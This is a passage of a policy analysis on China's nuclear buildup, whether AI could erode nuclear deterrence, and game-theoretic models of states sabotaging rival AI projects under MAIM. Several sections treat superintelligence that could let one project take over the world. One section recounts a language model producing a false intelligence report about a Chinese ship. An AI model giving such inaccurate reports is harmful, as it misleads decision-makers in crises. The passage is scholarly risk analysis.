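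Even empty silos make a disarming strike harder if the attacker can't tell which ones are empty. In 2006 an attacker could aim four warheads at each of China's 18 intercontinental missiles and use only 72. Aiming four at each of 320 silos would take 1,280, nearly three-quarters of deployed US warheads, and Russia would still have its whole arsenal. Aiming two at each would take 640 and, at the odds used earlier for a single silo, leave an average of 20 silos intact. If only 100 of the silos held missiles, about six missiles would survive. The United States could improve these odds by loading more warheads onto its own missiles, because the treaty that capped them, New START, expired in February. The Associated Press noted the expiry in *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks but* (2026).

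China has expanded its other forces too. Ellis (2025), in *The Challenge of a Rising, Nuclear-Armed China*, cites a Pentagon figure of around 400 intercontinental missiles and a congressional commission's estimate that nearly 100 can reach the continental United States. Choi reports that SIPRI's count of deployed Chinese warheads rose from 24 to about 34 in the year to January 2026. Some may be with mobile units on exercises, and others aboard a submarine on near-continuous patrol.

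The submarines are the weakest part of the force because they are noisy. On July 6, 2026, one of them fired what was probably a JL-2 missile more than 7,200 kilometers into the Pacific. From waters near China, a JL-2 can reach Hawaii and Alaska but not the rest of the United States. According to Kristensen and colleagues, the Pentagon believes China has already replaced its deployed JL-2s with the longer-range JL-3. A submarine with that missile can threaten American cities from seas where China's navy can protect it.

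China is also developing the ability to launch its missiles before an attack arrives. The Pentagon reports that Chinese satellites can detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command center within three or four minutes. Radars can then check the alarm. An American land-based missile takes roughly half an hour to reach China, which would leave about 26 minutes to decide and launch. A submarine missile fired from nearby might leave 11 minutes or less. In December 2024 China launched several intercontinental missiles in quick succession, which the Pentagon took as evidence that China could fire many silo missiles before an attack hit them, according to The Washington Times (2025).

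### Why China started building

One explanation is that Chinese leaders feared their old force could no longer survive an attack. In *The Dynamics of an Entangled Security Dilemma* (2023), Fravel, Hiim and Trøan found that Chinese strategists increasingly feared the United States would use a few low-yield nuclear weapons in a regional war, and that its conventional weapons and other non-nuclear capabilities could threaten China's nuclear forces. The researchers found limited evidence that China had changed its strategy of retaliating only after a nuclear attack.

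Missile defense makes this fear worse, because a defense that could not stop a full Chinese attack might stop the missiles left after an American first strike. Suppose the United States has 44 interceptors, each with an even chance of hitting its target. If 20 Chinese missiles survive, the United States can fire two interceptors at each, and five missiles get through on average. If only two survive, it can fire 22 at each and will almost certainly stop both. This assumes that the interceptors fail independently and that none are wasted on decoys, and neither assumption has been tested in war.

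The new silo fields fit this explanation well. They are too far inland for American conventional missiles to reach, and engineers linked to China's missile force had called for more silos before the construction became public. Other parts of the buildup fit it poorly. China is more than doubling its silos for the DF-5, a liquid-fueled missile that is probably easier to destroy than China's newer missiles, and it keeps building noisy submarines.

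Zhang attributes the timing of the buildup to a change of adversary. A 1965 plan aimed China's missiles at both superpowers, with targets ranging from Soviet cities to American bases in Asia, and the DF-5 was meant for the continental United States. After the 1969 border clashes with the Soviet Union, China redirected the program against that country. As a result, as late as 2019, most of China's warheads were on missiles that could not reach the American mainland. In Zhang's account, Chinese leaders decided the scale of the new force during military reforms in 2015 and 2016, after the United States had become the main adversary.

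If those dates are right, the buildup cannot have begun as a response to the low-yield warheads Washington announced in 2018 or its 2019 withdrawal from a treaty banning medium-range missiles. Those decisions could still have made the buildup larger. Zhang agrees with Fravel and colleagues that worry about survival was the main motive, so the two accounts mostly complement each other.

A third possibility is that China wants leverage in a war over Taiwan. The Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025) describes China's goals for 2027, which include a decisive victory over Taiwan and a "strategic counterbalance" to American nuclear forces. A stronger arsenal could let China use conventional force with less fear of American nuclear threats, much as the Chinese official quoted by Freeman claimed in the 1990s. The Pentagon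 also thinks China is seeking warheads with yields below 10 kilotons, which would suit its accurate regional missiles.

A shared deadline does not prove that one goal serves the other. CEPA, a Washington think tank, found no substantial evidence that China was likely to make nuclear weapons its main means of coercion in a conventional conflict. Chinese writings also contain little direct discussion of using the new arsenal to shield an invasion, though planners would have good reason not to publish any.

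Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment gives more weight to politics. In *Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy* (2024), he argued that Chinese leaders see a large arsenal as a source of national power that will make the United States accept China's rise. His argument doesn't require anyone in Beijing to have worked out how many warheads would survive an attack, and it would explain why China buys weapons that add little to survivability. The argument is hard to test because Xi Jinping and a few others make the decisions in private.

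The explanations lead to different expectations about when China will stop.

| Motive | Where the buildup should stop | Hardest evidence to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of counterforce and missile defense | When enough missiles would survive and get through, which depends on American defenses | Noisy submarines and more DF-5 silos |
| A new main adversary | When China can reliably hit back at the United States, well short of parity | Low-yield warheads |
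| Leverage over Taiwan | When China can match limited American nuclear use in the region | The large number of intercontinental silos |
| Status and leadership politics | At no particular military threshold, perhaps only at parity or after relations improve | Slower growth since 2024 |

China's decision to stop building in the 1980s is the best evidence that it might stop short of parity again. The recent slowdown could be a sign that it is doing so, but it could also be due to a plutonium shortage or to the anti-corruption campaign that has removed many senior officers from the missile force.

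In November 2026, President Trump told Fox News that China had offered to stop its buildup if the United States cut its arsenal by 2,000 weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). That cut would leave about 1,700, so attacking China's silos with four warheads each would use three-quarters of the American stockpile. China might make this demand because it fears a disarming strike, but it might also want to be treated as an equal. Trump's account of the offer may be inexact, too.

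### The years of exposure

A "window of vulnerability" is a period when one side is temporarily exposed. The phrase became popular in the United States around 1980, when critics of arms control warned that Soviet missiles would soon be able to destroy most American silos. A presidential commission answered in 1983 that American submarines and bombers made such an attack much less attractive. China had no comparable submarine and bomber forces to fall back on during its own window.

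In 1953, the growing Soviet nuclear arsenal was shrinking the American advantage, and President Eisenhower wondered whether Americans' duty to future generations might require them to start a war at the best moment. His administration later formally rejected preventive war. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear program in 1963 and 1964. There is no public sign that officials considered an attack again in 2021, when they could see more than 300 new silos that were still mostly or entirely empty.

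American presidents had little reason to strike China before its buildup made a strike less likely to succeed. Suppose that a president in 2020 thought a disarming strike had an 80% chance of success and expected this to fall to 20% by 2026. On the assumptions of the earlier comparison, striking makes sense only if the strike is less likely to fail than China is to attack anyway. If the president put the chance of a later Chinese nuclear attack at 2%, waiting would be better in both years, and the falling chance of success would not matter. At 30%, striking would make sense in 2020 but not in 2026, and the president would have a strong reason to hurry.

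A window is therefore most dangerous when the stronger side already expects a war. Relations between the United States and China were poor in 2021, but neither government seems to have thought nuclear war was likely. China also had mobile missiles by then, so the United States could have lost some cities if it had attacked to stop the buildup. Even with the buildup, China would still have a much smaller arsenal than the United States. Bombing just the empty silos would only have delayed the program and given China a reason to build faster.

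This was an easier test than the one in 1964. The United States was deciding whether to let a country that already had nuclear weapons become safer, and China could have used those weapons, though they were vulnerable, to retaliate if the United States made a mistake.

### Launching on warning

China now has less reason to fear that an American attack would destroy its ability to retaliate, which should make both governments calmer in a crisis. But fixed silos are still vulnerable to accurate warheads. China can preserve its ability to retaliate by building more silos than an attacker can reliably destroy, or by launching its missiles before the attack arrives. Launching early saves money on silos but gives leaders only minutes to find out whether an alarm is false.

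It is unclear whether China has decided to launch on warning. Chinese officials have said publicly that doing so would break China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first, and having the sensors doesn't commit a government to acting on their warnings. Still, a force that can launch within minutes needs warheads on its missiles in peacetime, which makes an accidental or unauthorized launch more likely than when China stored them separately.

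Conventional war creates a further danger, because nuclear and conventional forces often share radars and communications. The United States might attack these systems to win a battle near Taiwan. Acton (2018) warned that China or Russia could mistake such an attack for the first step in destroying its nuclear forces. Cyber operations may be especially risky, since a government that finds an intruder in its warning system cannot easily tell whether the intruder means to spy or to disable the system.

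The equipment may also be less reliable than it looks. According to Korda, the Pentagon found that corruption had contributed to problems such as malfunctioning missile silo lids. A leader who doubts that every silo will open may want to launch more missiles, or launch them sooner.

The new silos have not produced a stable balance in the wider relationship either. The United States is planning a much larger missile defense, and China is expanding its arsenal partly to counter such defenses. Washington and Beijing last held formal arms control talks in November 2023, and China declined to continue them because of American arms sales to Taiwan. On November 19, 2026, the presidents of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen and agreed to a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association reported that their statement repeated that a nuclear war "cannot be won and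 must never be fought" but set no limits on weapons.

### Accepting mutual vulnerability

The United States can be vulnerable to Chinese retaliation without accepting that vulnerability as policy. The Department of Defense already says China's buildup is making the American homeland more vulnerable. Accepting mutual vulnerability would mean telling China that the United States will not try to escape it, and limiting its missile defenses and counterforce weapons to match.

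Glaser and Fetter argued in 2016 that the United States should give up damage limitation against China, whose arsenal was then less than half its present size. The buildup has strengthened their technical argument, since there are now many more missiles to find and destroy. In *Why the United States Should Discuss Mutual Nuclear Vulnerability with China* (2022), Zhao argued for at least talking about mutual vulnerability and warned that competition would be much harder to contain if China felt it had to acquire nuclear forces for managing escalation.

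Opponents worry that if Chinese leaders were sure the United States would not risk a nuclear war, they might think a conventional attack on Taiwan was safer, as the stability–instability paradox predicts. Japan and other allies might also doubt that Washington would risk its own cities for theirs. Some American strategists see no reason to give up a means of saving millions of lives if deterrence fails.

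How China would respond if the United States accepted mutual vulnerability depends on why China is building up. If it fears a disarming strike, real limits on American missile defense could slow the buildup, but a statement of acceptance alone would do little. If its leaders mainly want recognition, the statement itself might matter more. If they are preparing to fight over Taiwan, acceptance could make them bolder. An American president unsure which motive dominates could offer talks and limits step by step, and see whether China slows down in return.

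Each government also tends to see its own forces as a response to the other's. In *Untangling the Nuclear Knot*, Zhao (2026) explains that American debates about nuclear primacy and damage limitation have helped persuade Beijing that the United States plans to fight and win a nuclear war. American strategists expect China to threaten nuclear escalation if it is losing a conventional war. Zhao sees little prospect of an arms control agreement soon. If the United States promised not to seek a disarming capability, Beijing could point to years of American articles about how to get one as a reason to doubt the promise.

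### Protecting an exposed AI project

A government with an exposed AI project could protect it in much the same ways. It could put its chips in hardened underground buildings or spread them over many more sites, as China spread its missiles over more silos. A large underground data center would be about as hard to hide as a silo field, because it needs excavation, power lines and cooling.

A rival would have more reason to attack during this transition than the United States had in 2021. China with 1,000 warheads would be harder to threaten, but it could not use them to take over the world. A government that believes in superintelligence may think that an AI project it can no longer sabotage could take over the world.

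Suppose a rival sees a 30% chance that the project will leave it permanently subordinate, and that successful sabotage would halve this danger. An attack now has a 70% chance of working, so it lowers the danger by 10.5 percentage points. Once the project has moved underground, an attack has only a 20% chance of working, so it lowers the danger by 3 points. If an attack at either time carries a 5% risk of a war as bad as subordination, the rival should attack now but not later. Starting to dig could therefore provoke the attack it was meant to prevent.

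The rival would be most alarmed if hardening began just as AI started to automate AI research, since it might see both as preparations for a final sprint to superintelligence. It would have less reason for alarm if hardening began years earlier, when superintelligence still seemed distant. It might also hold back from sabotage if it had a similar project to protect, doubted that sabotage would work, or feared nuclear or economic retaliation.

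China had a long time to escape its vulnerability. If it reaches 1,000 warheads by 2030, it will have done so about fifteen years after the reforms that set the scale of the buildup. An ordinary data center takes two years to build, and an underground one would presumably take longer. Even two years is more than the 18 months that AI Futures Project expects between automated machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists. A government that waited for automated engineering before it started digging would probably finish too late.

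An exposed AI project could move its chips faster by putting them in existing buildings, especially sites below 100 megawatts, which are hard to detect. But if the move put half the chips out of use for three months, the project would lose the equivalent of six weeks of its full computing capacity, and it might then run more slowly because its computers were farther apart. In a close race, a government might prefer to stay exposed and try to finish first.

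That choice is somewhat like launching on warning. A lab that expects to lose its data centers has a reason to use its best model while it still can, before safety testing is finished, perhaps to defend its networks or speed up its research. The more exposed the project, the stronger that pressure and the less time its owner has to check whether an attack is really coming.

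## Whether nuclear forces still protect a state that is behind in AI

A government that expects permanent subordination to a rival with superintelligence is assuming that its nuclear weapons would no longer protect it. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) think that whether deterrence survives matters more than who wins the AI race. If China won and deterrence survived, they argue, the United States could no longer police the world and might be unable to stop Chinese expansion in the South China Sea, but it could still deter an invasion of its own territory. If AI let the winner disable everyone else's nuclear arsenals, the winner could demand tribute or annex large parts of the world.

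Even a small nuclear arsenal can help protect a weak state from a much stronger one. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon points out that North Korea has 7% of America's population and a tiny economy, yet the United States can neither safely invade it nor make it stop building nuclear weapons. Fearon infers that AI could make a country enormously richer without enabling it to conquer a nuclear-armed rival.

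How much risk a government should run to stop a rival's AI project depends on how well its nuclear weapons would protect it if it fell behind. In the earlier example, a leader who thought subordination nearly as bad as nuclear war would accept a 90% risk of war to prevent it. If nuclear weapons would make losing the AI race only a fifth as bad as nuclear war, the leader should accept only a 20% risk. A government that trusts its missiles to protect it therefore has much less reason to bomb a rival's data centers.

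*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that a state that is behind in AI may not be able to rely on its nuclear missiles for deterrence much longer. A disarming strike has to destroy submarines, mobile launchers and silos all at once, before the target can launch on warning, and missile defenses have to stop whatever survives. Pimpale argues that these tasks have been physically possible but too expensive, and that by the mid-2030s AI could enable the country that leads in AI to afford them.

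### Finding submarines

One missile submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker would have to find every submarine at sea at the same time. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours that AI might pick out faint traces of a submarine by combining data from sonar, satellites and underwater drones. Pimpale adds that cheaper engineering could make it possible to build far more satellites and drones.

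Winter-Levy doubts that this would be enough. Radar barely works underwater, the ocean is noisy, and modern submarines are so quiet that they have sometimes collided with each other. A defender can also jam sensors or play recordings of a submarine from a decoy. During parts of the Cold War, the American navy tracked Soviet submarines well, partly because they had to pass through narrow straits, but never well enough for a disarming strike. Winter-Levy cites a study in which Tom Stefanick expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least another 20 years.

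Faster research could make submarines easier to find sooner than forecast. In *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine that by 2030 AI speeds up progress in undersea sensing tenfold. The next ten years would then bring a century's worth of advances, while the US Navy was still introducing submarines it had designed with slower progress in mind. This thought experiment speeds up only detection. AI could also help design quieter submarines and better decoys, but a state behind in AI would get less of that help.

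### Tracking mobile launchers

AI has a better chance against missiles on trucks. Governments already collect more satellite images and intercepted signals than their analysts can examine, and states such as China parade their launchers in public, so software can be trained to recognize them from pictures. If AI greatly reduced the area where each truck might be, an attacker would need far fewer warheads to cover it, even without knowing the truck's exact location.

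Bracken (2026), in *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age*, argues that AI, together with other technologies, can already track many targets that used to be safe because they moved, including missiles and submarines. One example in the paper is an insurance company that tracks its customers' driving through a phone app. This example is limited as a guide to tracking missiles, because the customers installed the app to get a discount, while missile crews try to avoid being found.

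Missile crews can also hide cheaply by hanging nets over roads, moving at night or under cloud, and building dummy launchers. If the attacker's AI couldn't tell 100 real launchers from 900 dummies, the attacker would have to treat all 1,000 as real. The Modern War Institute suggests that AI could also help with deception by inserting fake imagery into a rival's satellite feeds. The RAND researcher Edward Geist argues that combining so much unreliable data may be an unsolvable problem even for extremely advanced AI, though Winter-Levy is not sure he would go that far.

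### Defeating launch on warning

To keep a rival from launching on warning, an attacker must either strike before the rival can respond or interfere with the rival's warning system. Pimpale thinks that hackers probably could not shut down such a system, but that AI is now good enough at finding software flaws to help them confuse it, delay it or make its operators doubt it.

Even a brief delay could help the attacker, since China's leaders might have 11 minutes or less to respond to a missile launched from a submarine. But interference could backfire, because operators who see several sensors fail at once may conclude that an attack has begun. The attacker also could not test its software on the real system without risking discovery, so it would have to rely on a model of a network that its rival keeps secret.

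### Disrupting command

The attacker could instead try to stop the order to retaliate from reaching the missiles. This would also mainly buy time, because the victim may restore communications unless the attacker destroys its missiles first. Lalwani counts more than 150 systems in the American command network, including satellites, radars and mobile command posts. Some countries have bunkers about 700 meters underground that might survive even a direct nuclear hit, so finding them might not help the attacker.

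Some states have also planned for the loss of their leaders. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister that may tell the commander to retaliate if Britain has been destroyed. Russia reportedly still has Perimeter, a partly automatic Soviet system for retaliating after an attack has killed the leadership or cut it off.

Goldstein and Salib expect that states that fear AI will give more people the authority to launch nuclear weapons, or rely more on automatic launch systems. Either step would make retaliation more certain and an accidental war more likely. They also suggest that a desperate state could hide a stockpile on its own soil and threaten to cause a nuclear winter by setting it off, which no missile defense could prevent. That threat is much weaker than it sounds, because nuclear winter would come mainly from the smoke of burning cities, and bombs that exploded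 in a remote place would produce little of it.

### Intercepting what survives

Current American missile defenses might stop a single missile but not a large salvo. According to Winter-Levy, the United States has discussed spending about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's long-range missiles, though not Russia's.

Pimpale thinks AI could change the economics of missile defense. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, the defender loses the spending contest. The defender would win if it alone had advanced AI and this cut the cost of its interceptors to $100,000 while missiles still cost $1 million.

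But that example requires costs to fall a hundredfold, and Pimpale's own forecast for military hardware is tenfold. A tenfold fall would make an interceptor cost as much as a missile, and the attacker could regain the advantage by adding decoys, which are cheaper than either. Even a tenfold fall looks optimistic. Two rocket companies whose accounts Pimpale cites spend 49% to 69% of their money on research, development and overhead. If AI did all of that work for free, their costs would fall by a factor of two or three. The rest of the saving would have to come from production, which would still need materials and factories even if AI replaced some engineers and made components cheaper.

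Pimpale proposes putting tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. Rivals would see the launches and have years to respond, including with weapons that bypass the interceptors. Russia is developing Poseidon, a very long-range nuclear-powered torpedo, and Fearon notes that states could smuggle small bombs into a rival's cities much as gangs smuggle drugs.

### Would superintelligence change the answer?

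Many of these countermeasures take time, so their success depends largely on whether AI improves faster than a threatened state can adapt. Building interceptors or filling the sea with sensors would take years and be visible, but better software for analyzing data that a government already has could arrive suddenly and in secret. Mobile launchers may therefore be the first forces to become vulnerable without their owner knowing.

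Fearon believes that even a superintelligence would face limits. It could not predict a route that a missile crew chose by tossing a coin in private, or reliably estimate the chance that a strike with thousands of untested steps would succeed. Fearon admits having no answer to an AI that could brainwash a country's leaders, but thinks that policy discussion stops being useful if people may imagine any power that physics allows.

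In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) reply that a threat that is hard to imagine is not necessarily improbable. They suggest that humans guessing how superintelligence might disarm a nuclear power could be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. This is a good reason not to be certain that deterrence would survive, but it is no reason to think any particular method of disarming a country would work.

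*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* takes a middle position, that nuclear weapons give a state that is behind in AI only temporary protection. The state could use that time to build more resilient forces, but without AI comparable to its rival's it would eventually fall too far behind. This seems plausible if the rival keeps a large lead for many years. It is less convincing for a lead of a few months, because the rival would still have to turn superior designs into working satellites, drones and interceptors before they posed a threat.

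### Which state would lose confidence first

The table compares four nuclear states that could fall behind a rival in AI. It applies the same 95% loss to each stockpile to show the effect of size, although a real attack would destroy a larger share of some stockpiles than others.

| State | Warheads | Left after a 95% loss | Ways to avoid destruction | Warning of a missile attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
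| Russia | 4,400 | 220 | Submarines, mobile missiles, bombers, many silos | Satellites and radars |
| China | 620 | 31 | Mobile missiles, about 320 new silos, noisy submarines | New satellites and radars |
| Pakistan | 170 | 8 or 9 | Mobile missiles, dispersed aircraft, underground storage | Very little, with India minutes away |
| North Korea | 60 | 3 | Mobile missiles, underground sites | Very little |

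North Korea would probably have reason to lose confidence in its arsenal first. It has the fewest weapons and faces the country that leads in AI, whose missile defenses might stop a few surviving missiles. South Korea also plans to attack the North's missiles with conventional weapons in a war, and AI could help it find them. North Korea is Fearon's best example of what a small arsenal can do today, but its arsenal is also the one that better tracking would endanger most. Even so, three surviving warheads could destroy much of Seoul or Tokyo, which long-range missile defenses in the United States would not protect.

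Pakistan's position depends on India, which is not a leader in AI but could buy the technology or receive intelligence from a friendly power. Pakistan might also get help from China. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, warns that autonomous weapons with AI-assisted targeting could attack nuclear-related sites and provoke retaliation. Kimball writes that India made such an attack on Pakistan in 2025, but does not say what part AI played.

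China has more weapons than either, and its own AI industry could help it hide them. Russia has a much weaker AI industry but could lose nearly all its weapons and still destroy a large country. Judging by military strength alone, it should be the last of the four to worry. But Russia began developing Poseidon partly because it feared American missile defenses, which have never been close to capable of stopping its arsenal. Its leaders may therefore lose confidence in their nuclear forces long before they have good reason to.

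### When leaders believe the danger is real

Lalwani asks whether a president considering a disarming strike would trust an AI system to locate all of China's nuclear weapons when nobody could test its accuracy beforehand. The United States also never used its nuclear monopoly in the late 1940s to disarm the Soviet Union. Pimpale argues that accurate, low-yield weapons could make a strike more acceptable by reducing deaths in the target country from millions to tens of thousands. That might weaken a leader's moral objections, but the attacker's own cities would still be at risk.

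The threatened government needs much less evidence to act. A modest suspicion that its rival can find its missiles is enough reason to build more of them, put them on higher alert or let lower-ranking officers launch them. *Against racing to AGI* warns that states in this position have to take increasingly ambiguous signs of attack seriously. Rendall and colleagues conclude that fear of a first strike could make governments quick to launch in a crisis even if the fear is unjustified.

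AI can also create false beliefs directly. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) recounts a CNN report that an American military analyst used a language model that spring to write an intelligence report, which wrongly indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program. The US military quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force. Boarding one ship might not have started a war, despite the headline. But a similar false report that missiles were leaving their bases would be far more dangerous, because leaders would have only minutes to check it.

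Fearon considers a planned disarming strike unlikely and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other will strike first. A state that is behind in AI could make such a crisis less dangerous by protecting its nuclear forces early, for instance with decoys, which threaten nobody. It could also sabotage the rival's AI project, but Pimpale points out that this works only before the rival has trained AI good enough to give it a decisive lead. A government that believed its deterrent was about to fail would therefore have to sabotage the project soon, while it could still threaten nuclear retaliation if the rival hit back.

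## Judging a contest between a concentrated and a dispersed AI project

MAIM depends on governments fearing that a rival will wreck any bid for superintelligence. A government with a concentrated AI project has good reason to fear this, while one with a dispersed project can expect much of the project to survive an attack. How each government behaves depends on which projects are exposed to sabotage, and on whether an exposed project belongs to the country ahead in AI (the leader) or the one behind (the follower).

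### Four combinations of exposure

| Exposed projects | Whom fear of sabotage restrains | Who is tempted to strike |
|---|---|---|
| Both | Both, if each expects the other to hold back | Either, but especially the follower |
| Only the leader's | Perhaps the leader | The follower |
| Only the follower's | Perhaps the follower | The leader, if the follower starts to catch up |
| Neither | Nobody | Nobody, since sabotage would achieve little |

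A reader commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's essay points out that when both projects are exposed, a government that loses its own can still wreck its attacker's. A government that values its project therefore has a reason not to strike first. That reason is weaker for the follower, because it would escape a likely defeat if both projects were wrecked, whereas the leader would lose a likely victory.

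A state with almost no AI industry has even less to lose. Delaney suggests that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American AI, because Russia cannot otherwise compete. Hendrycks and Khoja think such a state might even prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models.

If only the leader's project is exposed, the follower has the motive and the means to strike it, and the leader cannot strike the follower's project in return. The leader can threaten some other punishment, disperse its project, or try to finish before the follower acts. Dispersing or rushing to finish would give the follower a reason to strike sooner. This is probably the most dangerous of the four combinations.

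If only the follower's project is vulnerable to sabotage, the follower can't use sabotage to prevent the defeat it fears. The leader could cripple the follower's project but has little need to while its lead is comfortable. If the lead shrinks, the leader may decide to strike.

When neither project is exposed to attack, a crisis is less likely to begin with a strike on data centers, but the threat of sabotage also does nothing to slow the race.

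### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose that a state gains $G$ if its project succeeds and loses $L$ if a rival sabotages it, and that $s$ is the chance of successful sabotage. The state should race if

$$(1-s)G - sL > H$$

where $H$ is the value of holding back. Let $G$ be 100 and $L$ be 50. An exposed state, with an 80% chance of suffering successful sabotage, gets an average of 20 − 40 = −20 by racing. A safer state, with a 20% chance, gets 80 − 10 = 70.

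One-sided exposure may restrain neither state. Racing is worth −20 to the exposed state, so if holding back is worth 0, it holds back while the safer state races. But holding back then means falling behind, and if that is worth −30, the exposed state does better by racing too.

Two exposed states can do better. If one holds back, the other gets 0 by holding back and −20 by racing, so it should hold back too. If one races, the other gets −30 by holding back and −20 by racing, so it should race. Each does what it expects the other to do, so restraint is possible but depends on trust.

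The case for mutual exposure is stronger if the loss from falling behind depends on the rival's chance of success. Suppose a state that falls behind a safer rival, which succeeds 80% of the time, loses an average of 30. Against an exposed rival, which succeeds 20% of the time, the average loss is only 7.5. An exposed state should then hold back even if its exposed rival races, because the rival will probably fail.

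### What would restore restraint

The next table changes one number at a time in the contest between an exposed state and a safer one. It shows when the exposed state would hold back even though the safer one is racing, and when the safer state would hold back if the exposed one does too.

| Number changed | Exposed state holds back if it is | Safer state holds back if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of successful sabotage | Above 87% | Above 67% |
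| Loss from sabotage | Above 62.5 | Above 400 |
| Gain from success | Below 50 | Below 12.5 |
| Cost of falling behind | Below 20 | No effect |

Modest changes are enough to restrain the exposed state, but restraining the safer state takes enormous ones. The exposed state could try to bring these about by threatening something other than its rival's AI project. If racing also carried a chance of a war that would inflict a loss of 1,000 on the safer state, that state should hold back once the chance passed 7%. The exposed state would have to convince its rival that a war over AI was that likely, and it would suffer in the war too.

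The danger of losing control of superintelligence can restrain a state however well it protects its data centers. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, assume a 15% chance that racing ends in catastrophe, based on surveys of AI researchers. If 15% of the projects that escape sabotage end that way, the safer state in the example should hold back if it would lose more than about 480 points in a catastrophe, nearly five times what it would gain by winning. Many people would say that human extinction is far worse than that. A government could still race if it thought the chance was much lower than 15%.

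Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, give a condition for mutual restraint between equal rivals. Let $A$ be the value of developing AGI first, $B$ the value of coming second, and $x$ the chance that a cautious country still wins against one that accelerates. Both countries bear an expected cost $c$ if either accelerates. Mutual caution is stable if

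$$c > (0.5-x)(A-B)$$

The right-hand side is what a country gains by accelerating while its rival stays cautious. With $A$ at 100, $B$ at 20 and $x$ at 0.2, it is 24. If the shared cost is below 24, each country accelerates whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did, provided the cost is above zero. If it is above 24, each country should be cautious if it expects the other to be, as with the two exposed states, so shared danger can restrain countries even without mutual exposure.

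That model also assumes that both governments see the danger in the same way. Roussel and colleagues let one country be ahead. In one case, which they call "Subversion", the leader pauses because it fears catastrophe and expects to win anyway, while the follower takes the chance to overtake it. Their model leaves out sabotage, but exposure to it could make this outcome worse. A cautious leader with a concentrated project would have to worry that the follower might race during the pause and then sabotage any attempt to resume.

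### Whether sabotage costs more than giving up

RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr object that a government has little to lose by ignoring a threat of sabotage, because it loses its AI program whether it halts the work or races and its rival sabotages it. In an essay for MIRI, David Abecassis argues similarly that the threat of a delay is weak against a state that hopes for world dominance or fears permanent defeat.

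In the example, the RAND objection amounts to setting the losses from sabotage and from falling behind both at 30. It assumes that the rival keeps racing, in which case racing is better at any chance of sabotage below 100%, because its worst result is the same as the certain result of giving up. If both would stop, holding back is worth 0, and an exposed state that races gets an average of 20 − 24 = −4, so stopping is slightly better. The objection is therefore much stronger when one project is dispersed, because its owner has little reason to stop.

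Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would do more than slow a state determined to race. They argue that threats against fully automated AI research might steer a state toward safer methods. They also argue that a state that hardens its project despite warnings reveals its intentions, and its rivals can then consider stronger measures.

A state could plausibly steer a rival toward safer methods even if the two are unequal. The other benefits, a delay and better information about the rival's aims, are less helpful if the rival ends up with a dispersed project, because the state may have gained them but lost its ability to stop the project.

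Abecassis points out that the threat could work better than average outcomes suggest, because governments are often averse to risk. An 80% chance of wasting a huge investment might deter a government even if the average outcome looked favorable. But fear can also make leaders more willing to gamble, and they may decline to restrain their own companies because they worry about losing whatever chance they have of winning.

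### Whether a government would carry out the threat

The RAND researchers also doubt that anyone would believe the threat. As Mazarr summarizes their argument in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, and each would be starting a war on uncertain intelligence about the other's progress. A state that reached superintelligence before the attack might also be able to block it. A rival would therefore have to act early, and Mazarr and his colleagues feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

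Hendrycks and Khoja answer that intelligence agencies and cyber commands need little excuse to spy on AI projects and prepare to disrupt them, since that is already their job. They reject the RAND researchers' claim that threats of sabotage are coercive, and regard a bid for total dominance as the aggressive act. They expect other governments to adopt this view as they learn what is at stake.

Each side is more persuasive about a different kind of attack. Governments would probably be willing to use cyberattacks, but Abecassis doubts that these could halt a project. Developers watch their training runs closely and may notice tampering well before a run ends. Their chips vary in type and owner, and an operator that notices an attack can turn off the power before the attack spreads. Missile strikes could do more damage, but few governments would order hundreds of them against a nuclear power.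 The gap between the attacks governments would order and the attacks that would work is smaller for a concentrated project, because a handful might be enough to halt it.

Delaney's estimate that MAIM has about a 25% chance of holding back American AI multiplies three guesses:

- There is a 70% chance that China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States builds superintelligence alone.
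- If so, there is a 60% chance that China takes action that delays American AI by at least six months.
- If China does that, there is a 60% chance that the United States backs down rather than risk a world war.

Delaney defines the second step as already including a six-month delay. The chance that sabotage causes such a delay is therefore 70% of 60%, or 42%, and the chance that it does so and the United States also gives way is 25%. The remaining 17% of cases, in which China attacks and the United States keeps going, are the most likely to end in a major war.

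Small changes in these guesses change the final figure a lot. It would be 39% if each guess were ten percentage points higher, and 15% if each were ten points lower. The second guess should also depend on how exposed the American project is. If dispersal reduced that guess from 60% to 20%, the chance of a six-month delay would fall from 42% to 14%.

### Preventive attack by the leader

In the RAND working paper *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) think a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one. They still think war is unlikely in absolute terms. Most discussion of MAIM instead imagines the follower attacking because it fears defeat.

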